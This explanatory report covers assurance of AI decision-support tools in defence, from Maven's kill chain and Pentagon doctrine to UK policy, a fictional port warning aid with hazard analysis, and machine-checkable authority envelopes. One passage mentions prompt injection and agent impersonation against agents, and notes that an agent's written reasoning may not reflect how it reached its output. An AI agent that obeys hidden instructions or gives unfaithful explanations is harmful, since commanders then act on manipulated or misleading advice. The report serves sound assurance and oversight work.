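# Assuring AI decision support in defence: authorization rules, traceable reasoning and degraded communications

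## Military decision support and the authority to act

A military decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces its development from decision trees that specialists wrote by hand to models that learn patterns from large volumes of data. The newer tools sort sensor feeds, rank targets, propose courses of action and allocate forces, but a commander or their delegate still makes the decision. Targeting attracts most of the attention, but the same approach suits other staff work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined ammunition resupply for Army fires units and the 72-hour cycle in which staffs plan daily air sorties. In both cases the main obstacle was the data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets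 that only one unit holds.

The best-documented of these tools is the US Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to help analysts who were watching drone video for sixteen hours a day. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in May that Maven had more than 50,000 users and, with a companion data platform, had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran that began in February (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, puts the number of users nearer 80,000, but that figure extrapolates from a 2025 count and Palantir's claim that use doubles every six months. By March, every US combatant command, the joint headquarters that run operations, was using Maven, according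 to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that Russia, China and Israel are adopting comparable systems.

### From detection to strike

Soldiers call the sequence of steps that ends in a strike the kill chain. If a drone films a truck on a road, for example, a computer-vision model compares the image with the classes of object it learned in training and, in Maven, draws a yellow box around the truck on an analyst's screen. AI was first used in the kill chain for this step, called detection, because people could not review images as fast as they arrived. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

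A box labelled "truck" on a video doesn't show whose truck it is. To identify it, an analyst confirms or corrects the label and compares the video with radar, intercepted signals and older images. Maven puts these on one map; the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Language models now help with this work too, and Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, has described them processing thousands of detections, finding patterns over time and helping analysts interpret what an adversary intends.

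Next the staff decide how important the truck is compared with the other targets they could strike. Some systems do this ranking themselves. Israel's Lavender ranks people by a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Most of what is known about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A companion system, Gospel, covers buildings, tunnels and other structures.

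The next step is weapon pairing, which means choosing the aircraft, missile or gun to strike the truck. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks candidates, and the user compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel. A person with the authority to decide then approves or refuses the strike. If it is approved, the user can order it from the same screen and watch the result through the same sensors. Stanley has said that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people.

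Linking the steps also lets an early mistake affect later ones, since each step takes the previous one's output as its input. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The software was correct that there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the failure was in identification, and a more accurate detector would not have prevented it.

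### The kinds of AI inside the chain

Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. This is practical advice for anyone evaluating a tool, since a product like Maven contains several kinds of AI.

An image classifier turns pixels into a box, a label and a score. This output explains little, and the score is not a true probability unless someone has checked it against results. The classifier can miss an object or report one that is not there, and its accuracy can fall when the scenery, weather or camera differs from its training data. The military ethicist Joseph Chapa told a congressional hearing in September that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce substantially different outputs. Even a large number of training images may cover little. The maker of a South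 Korean anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate is equal to between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video. The comparison is a little harsh, because separately chosen frames vary more than continuous film.

An optimiser searches for the option that scores best under a formula, within limits such as range and fuel. When it fails, the calculation is typically correct but the formula is wrong for the decision. For example, one aircraft may be six minutes away with a large bomb and another eleven minutes away with a small one. A formula that counts only time ranks the first aircraft higher, even if the target is beside houses. Adding a limit on blast radius would rank the second higher. A reviewer can read the formula, rerun the calculation and see which term decided the ranking, if the developer has kept the formula simple enough and the staff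 have saved the inputs.

Language-model agents are the newest kind of decision support. An agent repeatedly plans, queries a database or calls another program, and reads the result before planning again. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) presents a concept for the Brazilian forces built around such agents and reviews how they fail. Reliability drops as the chain of actions lengthens, because agents plan badly, lose track of earlier information and build on their own errors. An attacker can also hide instructions in the material an agent reads, or impersonate another agent, and some of these attacks succeeded every time in systems without adequate safeguards. An agent can write out reasons for its recommendation, but this stated reasoning may not reflect how the model reached the output. It is therefore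 a less dependable explanation than an optimiser's formula, though much easier to read.

When a tool mixes these components, investigators first have to locate the source of an error. Homeland Security Newswire describes a case in which an AI system with access to signals intelligence and public data led US analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded it. A misread document, a false match between two records or planted false information could each produce that result, and each would need a different fix.

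### Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human input at the time. Such weapons have existed for decades, including some anti-radar missiles that find their own targets after launch. They differ formally from decision support in that the person decides beforehand, by releasing the weapon within certain limits, rather than deciding on each target after software has put it forward. The boundary is not fully settled, and Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

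Decision support is not automatically safer than autonomous weapons. Wood and colleagues think the worries about narrowly limited autonomous weapons are mostly about reliability and predictability. Tools that nominate targets raise a further problem, because people can let the tool judge who may die while still formally making that judgment themselves.

Speed is one thing that weakens the distinction between decision support and the authority to act. Stanley told Congress that Maven and its companion platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". At the September hearing, covered in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A person may lack the time, information or practical ability to challenge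 a recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes a challenge even less likely.

The severity of this problem is hard to judge from public figures. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. If one officer had approved them all, that officer would have had about 86 seconds for each; twenty officers working in parallel could have spent nearly half an hour on each. Staffs had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. Stanley also gave a slower figure, a fall from weeks to hours in the time Central Command needs to synchronise targeting, so "seconds" presumably describes only some steps. None of these figures measures how long the approver has to review the evidence, which is the time that matters.

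The other pressure comes from software that starts the next step itself. In June the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* includes an assurance that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Even if that is accurate, the agents may still have a good deal of influence, because whatever filters the findings also determines which possible targets a commander sees.

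In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what US forces fire at, without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report in June. A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. The change matters most when an operator is distracted or a radio link is dead, because a system that needs a person to start each action does nothing, while one under monitoring, on the ordinary reading of the word, carries on until someone stops it.

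The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the reply describes present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. However, the reply does not specify which decisions count as critical. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

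A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in September, when Military Times was still citing the 2023 directive (3000.09), and no replacement appears to be public as of early December. The changes since then have been organisational. A Super Intelligence Office now supports Maven, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command covers drones and robots, so it does not change who approves a recommendation from a tool like Maven.

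### Authority and the law of attack

Authority is the standing power to order or take a class of actions. A commander holds it by appointment and can delegate part of it within limits, such as the authority to strike vehicles of a certain type in a certain area until a certain date. Delegation does not relieve the commander of responsibility. Authorization is the narrower permission to take one particular action at one time, under authority that is still current. A recommendation can therefore be right about the target even when nobody present may act on it, for example because the delegation has lapsed or the vehicle has left the permitted area.

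Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and how military units may use force. They reflect political and military choices as well as legal ones. They can be stricter than the law of armed conflict, but they cannot permit what it forbids.

That law places three main duties on an attacker. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives; civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Because precaution continues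 after approval, a tool that speeds up approval but does not pass on later sensor data supports only part of this duty.

None of these duties mentions AI. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Discussing the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the top US military officer, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, and on any AI output within it. A commander can answer that only if someone established beforehand what the tool could be relied on to do.

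### What assurance means

Assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated context. The justification consists of evidence and an argument that other people can inspect and challenge.

Testing supplies part of the evidence for an assurance argument. If a classifier labels 970 of 1,000 test images correctly (an invented figure), someone still has to argue that the test images resemble what the tool will see in use, that the 30 errors are not mostly images of ambulances, and that analysts under time pressure will catch enough of the tool's errors. Compliance means meeting the rules that apply, which does not guarantee reliability. A tool can satisfy every policy in force and still be unreliable over snow if no policy covers snow conditions. Accuracy does not guarantee compliance either, since a very accurate tool can break a record-keeping rule. The assurance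 argument therefore needs both test results and compliance findings, and it must also address hazards that neither covers.

Compliance with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, which date from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules, is uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the tool continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem, since the division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of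 its ten authorized posts.

The number of AI agents to check is growing quickly. Stanley counted over 60,000 on the department's general-purpose platform in May, though the examples in his statement are mostly desk work such as searching the US Code. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

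## Setting the scope, the hazards and the main claim

Assurance needs a stated claim and context, so a team's first job is to write down what the tool is for, where people will use it, who relies on it and what the team has to show. The team can do most of this before it has any software to test.

One public framework, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), comes from staff of the US Defense Department's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It is built around one top-level claim: for as long as people use the system, and provided they keep to a "defined scope", it will produce the "intended outcomes" and the risks it creates will not be "unacceptable".

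A "defined scope" requires written limits, "intended outcomes" require a statement of what the mission should gain, and "unacceptable" requires someone with the authority to decide how much risk is too much. Kapusta and colleagues accept that some risk will remain. They ask whether the known remaining risks, and the chance that the team has misunderstood them, fit the mission, the policy and the organisation's tolerance for risk. They count damage to the mission or to society as harm, alongside injury and damage to property, so a decision support tool that overlooks an attacker does harm even if it injures nobody itself.

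The framework has three phases: prepare for assurance, establish it through repeated assessment and improvement until the relevant people accept the case, and maintain it after fielding. The preparation phase has eight steps, which a team will usually revisit as the design changes:

1. Open an assurance plan with initial objectives, resources and a timeline.
2. Describe the mission need, including the operating environment, how people do the job now and what should change.
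3. Document the system, its users and its expected use, including foreseeable misuse.
4. Set out what is specific to AI: the models, the data, the policies that apply, how people and the AI interact, and who is accountable.
5. Define the claims and sub-claims that together support the top-level claim.
6. Decide what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will accept it.
7. Complete the plan with activities, roles, responsibilities and a schedule.
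8. Write the protocols for monitoring, changes and incidents after release.

A team that decides on its claims and the evidence they require before testing can't later choose claims to fit its results.

The framework sets no acceptable error rate, names no method for finding hazards and assigns no roles. By its own account, programmes will need more detail to apply it. Two teams could follow it faithfully and still set very different standards. Its best argument is for combining reviews that usually run separately. In one of its examples, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither group notices that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews.

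### British policy on tools that advise

British policy is more specific. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), explicitly covers tools for developing courses of action, allocating tasks and planning logistics. It treats these as "digital systems", which send their output to a person or another system, and separates them from robots. Errors in a digital system can be harder to notice than a robot driving into a wall, because a wrong answer from a language model may look credible to the operator.

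Paragraphs 37 to 43 deal with digital systems. Teams must label the system as AI-based and mark any product that AI helped to make, such as a document or an image. Most of the other provisions use "should", which in the directive means recommended practice. Teams should identify the operating scope, meaning the conditions they designed and tested the tool for, including its context of use and the digital systems around it. If the tool advises an operator, they should identify alternative sources of information and where those come from, to understand how far the AI influences the decision. The risk analysis for the whole system should then include that influence and its consequences.

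Although JSP 936 uses "should" for the operating scope, its other paragraphs require teams to define the operating context and explain it to operators and risk owners. Teams must also test across the whole scope, including its edges, and demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside it. The advice on alternative sources has no equivalent backing, which is a weakness because an operator with nothing to compare a recommendation against can only accept it or refuse it on instinct. Listing a second source doesn't show that it is independent. If the operator's ordinary radar display and the AI tool both use the same radar, a radar fault will affect both, and they will still agree.

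The directive requires a hazard analysis (paragraphs 141 and 142), in which the team must look for safety and security hazards that the AI introduces. If the tool uses machine learning, the directive recommends that the analysis also cover the ways data can fail. The team must pass any new hazard to the people who manage safety for the whole system, who turn it into a requirement. With ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement down to the code that meets it, but with machine learning this is often not possible. The hazard list is one of the few places where a reviewer can still see why a requirement exists.

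Version 1.1 of the directive, JSP 936, from November 2024, still appears to be the current public version. The UK Ministry of Defence committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review fell due last month. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) stated that the policy would change as the technology did. Its *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a June letter from the defence secretary and senior officials, promises a new strategic approach and further work on the legal and ethical framework, but does not mention JSP 936. Contractors to the ministry should ask which version applies.

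The ministry's AI Practitioner's Handbook includes a template called the system card, which Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes as a single source for a system's risks and environment. A training site made with the defence laboratory Dstl sets out five opening questions from the directive's companion volume: what the team wants to achieve, why it is using AI, whom the tool might affect, where people will use it and how it might fail (AI Knowledge Tree's *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?*). The last question also covers disuse, meaning what would be lost if people stopped using the tool.

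### A fictional port-approach warning aid

The port-approach warning aid is a fictional tool, and every number given for it is illustrative. It runs in a naval watch room beside a commercial harbour. It combines coastal radar, identity and position reports from ships' transponders, and images from shore cameras and a drone into one track per vessel, then ranks the vessels by how likely they are to threaten the port. For each vessel, it recommends watching, hailing by radio, sending a patrol boat to intercept, or referring the vessel to headquarters for engagement.

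A watch officer decides. The officer can order hailing and interception within the approach area, but only headquarters can authorize force beyond self-defence. The link to headquarters sometimes fails. The five questions produce a scope statement like this:

| Question | Answer for the fictional aid |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | To warn the watch officer of possible threats early enough to hail or intercept them |
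| Why use AI? | Up to 60 vessels may be in the approach at once, and the watch can follow about 15 closely by hand |
| Whom does it affect? | Watch officers, patrol crews, headquarters, merchant and fishing crews, and people in the port |
| Where and when? | Within 12 nautical miles of the harbour entrance, day and night, with visibility above 1 nautical mile, one patrol boat available, and the headquarters link working or not |
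| How might it fail? | Through the hazards below, or because officers stop consulting it |

The "where and when" row needs the most care, particularly if the team buys its tracking model from a supplier to commercial ports. Such a model's training data comes mostly from ships whose crews want to be seen, whereas an attacker may switch off the transponder or broadcast another ship's identity. JSP 936 requires teams that buy civilian robotic systems to identify and test for such differences between civilian and military use, and the same reasoning applies to an advisory tool.

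The team also has to list the officer's alternative sources. The harbour master's arrivals list, a lookout with binoculars and the patrol crew's own observations are largely independent of the aid, but the plain radar display is not.

### Deriving the hazards

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is more systematic than a brainstorm, which tends to find the hazards that people already worry about. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The US military's system safety standard lists an alternative, functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each function fails. STPA suits the warning aid better because an officer can approve a bad recommendation unread without any component having failed.

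STPA begins with the losses the team wants to prevent. For the fictional aid, these are death or injury aboard a harmless vessel, the loss of a patrol crew, a successful attack on the port, and the use of force without authority. The team then draws a diagram of who controls what. Headquarters gives the officer orders and authority, and the officer directs the radio operator and the patrol boat. Information comes back through the sensors, the aid and the officer's reports.

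The team then asks how each order could cause a loss. Someone might fail to give the order when the port needs it, give it when it would do harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or let it run too long. Finally, the team asks why a competent person would do any of these things with the information in front of them.

Take the order to intercept. It could come too late because the aid is showing an old position: a boat at 30 knots covers about 930 metres in a minute, so a patrol crew working from a two-minute-old track could be nearly two kilometres out. The order could also run too long. Headquarters may learn that the vessel is harmless while the link is down, and the patrol boat will carry on. Working through the other orders in the same way gives eight hazards:

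| Hazard | How it arises | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A sensor or link delays updates and the aid ranks vessels on old positions or identities | The patrol boat goes to the wrong place, or the officer refers the wrong vessel |
| False identity | A crew broadcasts another ship's identity, or the aid attaches a report to the wrong radar track | The watch trusts an attacker or suspects a harmless crew |
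| Missed vessel | A small wooden boat without a transponder returns a weak radar signal and ranks low | An attack reaches the port |
| Missing option | The aid lacks current data on the radio or patrol boat and leaves an action off its list | The officer chooses a harsher action than necessary |
| Exceeded authority | The officer follows a recommendation beyond the area, time or type of action that current authority allows | Force without authority |
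| Approval without scrutiny | Fatigue, time pressure or a long run of good recommendations leads the officer to accept one unread | An error in the aid becomes an order |
| Lost contact | The link fails after a referral, and the reply or a later withdrawal does not arrive | The watch acts on a cancelled permission, or nobody acts |
| Use outside scope | Fog or an unusual crowd of boats takes the aid beyond its tested conditions without a warning | The officer relies on a ranking with no evidence behind it |

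The hazards can combine. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) repeats an allegation that the US strike on a school in the Iran war relied on out-of-date data, after an algorithm reportedly identified the target and human oversight failed to catch the error. If that account is right, the out-of-date data led to the strike only because oversight also failed.

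AI Knowledge Tree's *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations* includes a similar hypothetical training case, in which a commander under time pressure launches a strike based on flawed data about where civilians are. It suggests showing uncertainty, offering alternative courses of action and encouraging commanders to pause where possible. All three are sensible, but a pause is only useful if there is time for one. In the fictional port, a boat travelling at 30 knots arrives 24 minutes after the aid detects it at 12 nautical miles. If the aid first detects it at two nautical miles, the officer has four minutes.

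### Rating two hazards

Risk combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. The usual American scale comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Severity runs from catastrophic, which includes any death, through critical and marginal to negligible. Likelihood runs from frequent through probable, occasional and remote to improbable, with a further level for hazards that the team has eliminated. A matrix turns each pair into a high, serious, medium or low risk. The likelihood refers to the harm, but people often enter the likelihood of the hazard by mistake. For example, the aid may show old data (the hazard) every day without anyone dying (the harm).

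For stale data, suppose the watch refers 60 vessels for engagement over the aid's ten-year life, and one referral in 20, or three in total, rests on old data. Suppose also that the officer and headquarters together miss the problem one time in ten, and that one in ten of those misses kills someone harmless. The expected number of such events is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03, or roughly a 3 per cent chance over the aid's life. If the project defines "probable" as between 1 and 10 per cent, stale data is catastrophic and probable, which is a high risk in the matrix.

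The harm depends on which option the aid leaves out, so the team would have to rate each case separately. If the aid leaves out hailing, the officer may send the patrol boat to stop a fishing crew who would have answered the radio. The likely harm is an injury that keeps a sailor off work for a few days, which counts as marginal. If the chance of at least one such injury over ten years is above 10 per cent, the project would call it frequent, and the risk is serious on the matrix. If the aid instead left out interception, its list would go straight from hailing to referral, and someone could die.

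These inputs are invented, and a real team would rarely know them well, but the arithmetic shows which assumption matters most. If tired people miss half of the stale referrals instead of a tenth, the chance of a death rises to about 15 per cent, so the rating for stale data depends on how often people approve referrals without scrutiny. If a clear display of the data's age cut the misses to one in 100, the chance would fall to 0.3 per cent. The project might call that occasional, and the risk would still be high in the matrix. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent for "remote", the misses would have to fall below one in 300 before the rating dropped to serious. A display probably can't achieve that, so the team should require the aid to withhold a referral when its data are too old.

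The scale has limits for decision support. It comes from work on preventing accidental death, injury and damage, so a missed attack or an unauthorized use of force has no obvious place in it unless the team writes its own severity definitions. The standard also assesses software separately, grading it by how much control it has and how severe the consequences could be. An advisory tool can look harmless on that measure because the officer formally has all the control.

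### From the main claim to sub-claims

For the fictional aid the main claim might read: within its written scope, the aid helps watch officers find and respond to threats to the port, without unacceptable risk to anyone it affects, for as long as the navy uses it. Nobody can test that sentence directly. The team breaks it into sub-claims that people can test, and checks that each hazard has at least one sub-claim to answer it:

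- The written scope covers the conditions that the watch actually meets, and the aid warns the officer when conditions leave it (use outside scope).
- The aid finds and identifies vessels well enough, and early enough, for the watch to act (missed vessel, false identity).
- It marks or withholds a recommendation when its data are too old or its sources conflict (stale data, false identity).
- Its list contains every feasible action that the officer has the authority to order (missing option).
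- Nobody can carry out a recommendation beyond current authority, whether or not the link is working (exceeded authority, lost contact).
- Officers with a realistic workload catch enough of the aid's wrong recommendations (approval without scrutiny).
- A reviewer can reconstruct any recommendation and what the officer did with it.
- All of this stays true after updates to the aid or changes at the port.

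The sub-claim about reconstruction does not address a specific hazard, but nobody could investigate any of the hazards without it. "Enough" and "well enough" need numerical thresholds before testing starts. One benchmark in JSP 936 is that the AI performs at least as well overall as whatever it replaces, which here is the watch room before the aid was introduced. This is a reasonable minimum if the watch room's earlier performance was acceptable and was measured.

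A sub-claim also has to be specific enough for a test to refute. For example, a test could refute "officers on a night watch reject at least nine in ten planted errors", but almost no test result would refute "officers use the aid responsibly".

To check for gaps, the team can suppose that every sub-claim is true and ask whether the main claim could still be false. The main claim for the aid could be, because two attackers might arrive from different directions when the port has only one patrol boat. No improvement to the aid would fix that, so the team should record the limit as an assumption and tell whoever accepts the risk. The team can leave the formal notation for such arguments until the evidence exists.

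### How a badly drawn scope defeats later work

The main claim applies only within the scope, so a team can make it easier to prove by shrinking the scope. Suppose the fictional team limited the scope to times when all sensors and the headquarters link are working. Tests would be simpler and the results better. But if the cameras and drone are unavailable 20 per cent of the time and the link fails independently 10 per cent of the time, the aid is out of scope 28 per cent of the time. Officers would probably keep using it, since nothing on the screen would look different. An attacker who can jam a link could also choose when to push the aid out of scope. JSP 936 guards against this by requiring assurance of a tool's behaviour wherever it may reasonably be expected to leave its scope, and it notes that an adversary may be the cause.

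A scope can also be too wide. Suppose it is only "coastal waters, all weather", and the aid finds 98 per cent of small boats in clear air but 70 per cent in fog. If fog makes up 2 per cent of the test recordings, the overall result is about 97 per cent, which may well satisfy the team. In a winter with fog a quarter of the time, the figure falls to 91 per cent and the aid misses more than three times as many boats, even though the software is unchanged and nobody falsified a test. If the scope had included a visibility limit, the team would have had to report results near that limit separately and decide what the aid should do beyond it.

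The officers' working conditions are the easiest part of the scope to leave out. If the scope lists weather and sensors but not workload, the team can test with rested officers who have one screen and no other tasks. In real use, an officer may be working at three in the morning and answering the harbour radio at the same time. However many officers took part, the team would learn little from the test about whether officers approve recommendations without scrutinising them.

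Late changes to the scope also cause trouble. If a commander asks for coverage out to 20 nautical miles instead of 12, the sea area nearly triples. The radar is less likely to detect small boats at the new edge, the officer has more vessels to follow, and the authority to intercept may still end at 12 miles. The team would have to revisit its evidence on detection, workload and authority before making the same claim again.

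## Writing authority as rules a machine can check

The fictional team can test its claim that nobody exceeds current authority only if someone has written that authority down precisely. Commanders usually write it as prose. Officers who trained together can follow an order such as "intercept suspicious small craft in the approaches tonight", but software can't determine from it which craft are suspicious, where the approaches end or when the night is over. An authority envelope specifies each of these points in a separate field, so a program outside the AI model can check each request against them before anyone acts.

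### From an order to an envelope

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing machine-checkable rules into the ordinary operation order. The planner keeps the usual format and pairs each relevant paragraph with a deterministic rule, which states a condition, the act it permits or forbids and any notice it requires. The officer who approves the plan also approves the rules. The practical advantage is that a legal officer can read each paragraph and its rule side by side. The only worked example is a fictional rescue drone.

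*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) points out that policy engines, the programs that evaluate formal rules, can be used only after experts have translated the written text into logic. It proposes using language models to extract the rules. Wood and colleagues warn that such models may oversimplify military guidelines, or omit or alter key terms. Suppose an order allows interception "after two unanswered hails on different channels". A draft rule that leaves out the last three words still looks correct, but it would let the watch intercept a crew that missed both hails because its radio was on another channel. A model can write the first draft, but the staff who issued the order should check it against cases they have worked out by hand.

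The fields follow from the ways a commander can limit a delegation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for authorizing AI agents, lists limits on actions and resources, on conditions, on time, on how far recipients may pass the authority along, and on how many people must agree. For one night at the fictional port, the envelope might read:

| Field | Entry (fictional) |
|---|---|
| Who delegates | The duty commander at headquarters |
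| To whom | The watch officer on duty, who may not delegate further |
| Actions | Hail by radio; send the patrol boat to intercept |
| Targets | Any surface vessel except warships and rescue vessels |
| Area | Within 12 nautical miles of the harbour entrance |
| Time | 20:00 to 08:00 local time |
| Quantity | Any number of hails; four interceptions |
| Evidence | For an interception, a position under 30 seconds old from two independent sensors, and two unanswered hails on different channels |
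| Approval | The watch officer, or the duty commander if sources conflict about the vessel's identity |

Naming a role instead of a person keeps the authority valid when the shift changes, though the program then needs a reliable record of who is on duty. The officer can order only the actions listed in the envelope. Attack isn't listed, so it is ruled out without anyone having to think of every kind of force and ban it. The quantity limit could reflect fuel, crew rest or the political consequences of stopping ships. The evidence entry addresses the stale-data hazard.

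Three requests show how the check works. At 22:10 the officer asks to intercept a motorboat seven miles out. The crew has ignored two hails on different channels, radar and the drone's camera agree, the position is 12 seconds old, and the watch has used one interception. The request satisfies every field, so the program allows it and reduces the number of interceptions left from three to two.

At 23:40 another boat, whose crew ignored two hails at 11 miles, turns toward the open sea. It is 12.6 miles from the entrance when the officer asks to intercept it. The request meets every other condition, but the program rejects it because nobody can approve an interception there under this envelope. The officer can still ask headquarters for new authority.

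At 01:15 a vessel five miles out is broadcasting the identity of a scheduled ferry, but the camera shows a hull half the ferry's length. The vessel has not answered two hails. The action, area, time, quantity and evidence all pass the checks, but approval moves to headquarters because the broadcast and the camera image conflict on the vessel's identity. The program holds the request and sends it to the duty commander with the broadcast identity and the camera data.

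Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe similar outcomes for AI agents in general. An agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. They also show that checking requests one at a time can miss forbidden combinations of actions. For example, a firm may let an employee draft and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. At the port, an officer who manually corrects a vessel's identity probably shouldn't be the only person to approve an interception based on that correction. To enforce such a rule, the program has to check earlier actions as well as the current request.

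### Why delegated authority can only shrink

Headquarters can't give the watch officer more than it holds itself. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a draft architecture for AI agents, write this as four conditions on a child delegation and its parent, where ⊆ means "is a subset of":

- permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent)
- scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent)
- budget(child) ≤ remaining budget(parent)
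- end time(child) ≤ end time(parent)

The rule extends to chains of any length. If the second delegation is within the first, and the third is within the second, then the third is also within the first. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses this step to prove the general case by induction.

The four conditions need some additions before a military staff could use them. A child envelope should start no earlier than its parent. It may add evidence and approval requirements but not drop any of its parent's. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore make approval requirements carry over to any agent that takes on part of a task.

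Comparing scopes also takes care, because a circle with a smaller radius doesn't always fit inside a larger one. A ten-mile circle around a buoy three miles out reaches 13 miles from the harbour entrance, so part of it falls outside the 12-mile circle.

Budgets cause a subtler problem, because grants that each pass the third condition can together exceed the budget. Suppose headquarters has four interceptions left for the night and grants "up to four" to each of two watch rooms. Both grants pass because neither exceeds four, but together the rooms can order eight interceptions. If each room could then grant "up to four" to each of two boats, the total would be 16. In general, if each holder grants its full budget to b recipients, a budget of B becomes B × bᵏ after k levels of delegation.

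Sharma and Shah therefore require the budgets of concurrent children to total no more than the parent has left. The accounting must also be atomic, meaning the program reads and reduces the balance in one indivisible step. Otherwise two grants issued at the same instant could both draw on the same four interceptions. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for software agents, treats the budget as a loan that cannot exceed the parent's balance and is returned when the child finishes. For interceptions, only the unused part should be returned. Lending each room two interceptions lets both work without contact, but one room may run out while the other has some to spare. A shared counter avoids that waste but needs a working link.

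A proof about the rules doesn't guarantee that the software catches every breach. In Tripathi and colleagues' evaluation, their runtime intervened on 94.8 per cent of events that violated policy, and agents still completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. Missing about one in twenty violations might be tolerable for office software, but not for the use of force.

Shrinking only limits how much authority a person can pass on; whether they may pass on any is a separate decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent may be competent to do a task without being able to judge whether another agent is competent or trustworthy, which is a good reason to keep the two apart. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a system for AI agents that work in chains, gives each grant a depth number that must fall with every delegation. A holder at depth zero, like the fictional watch officer, can act but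 can't delegate.

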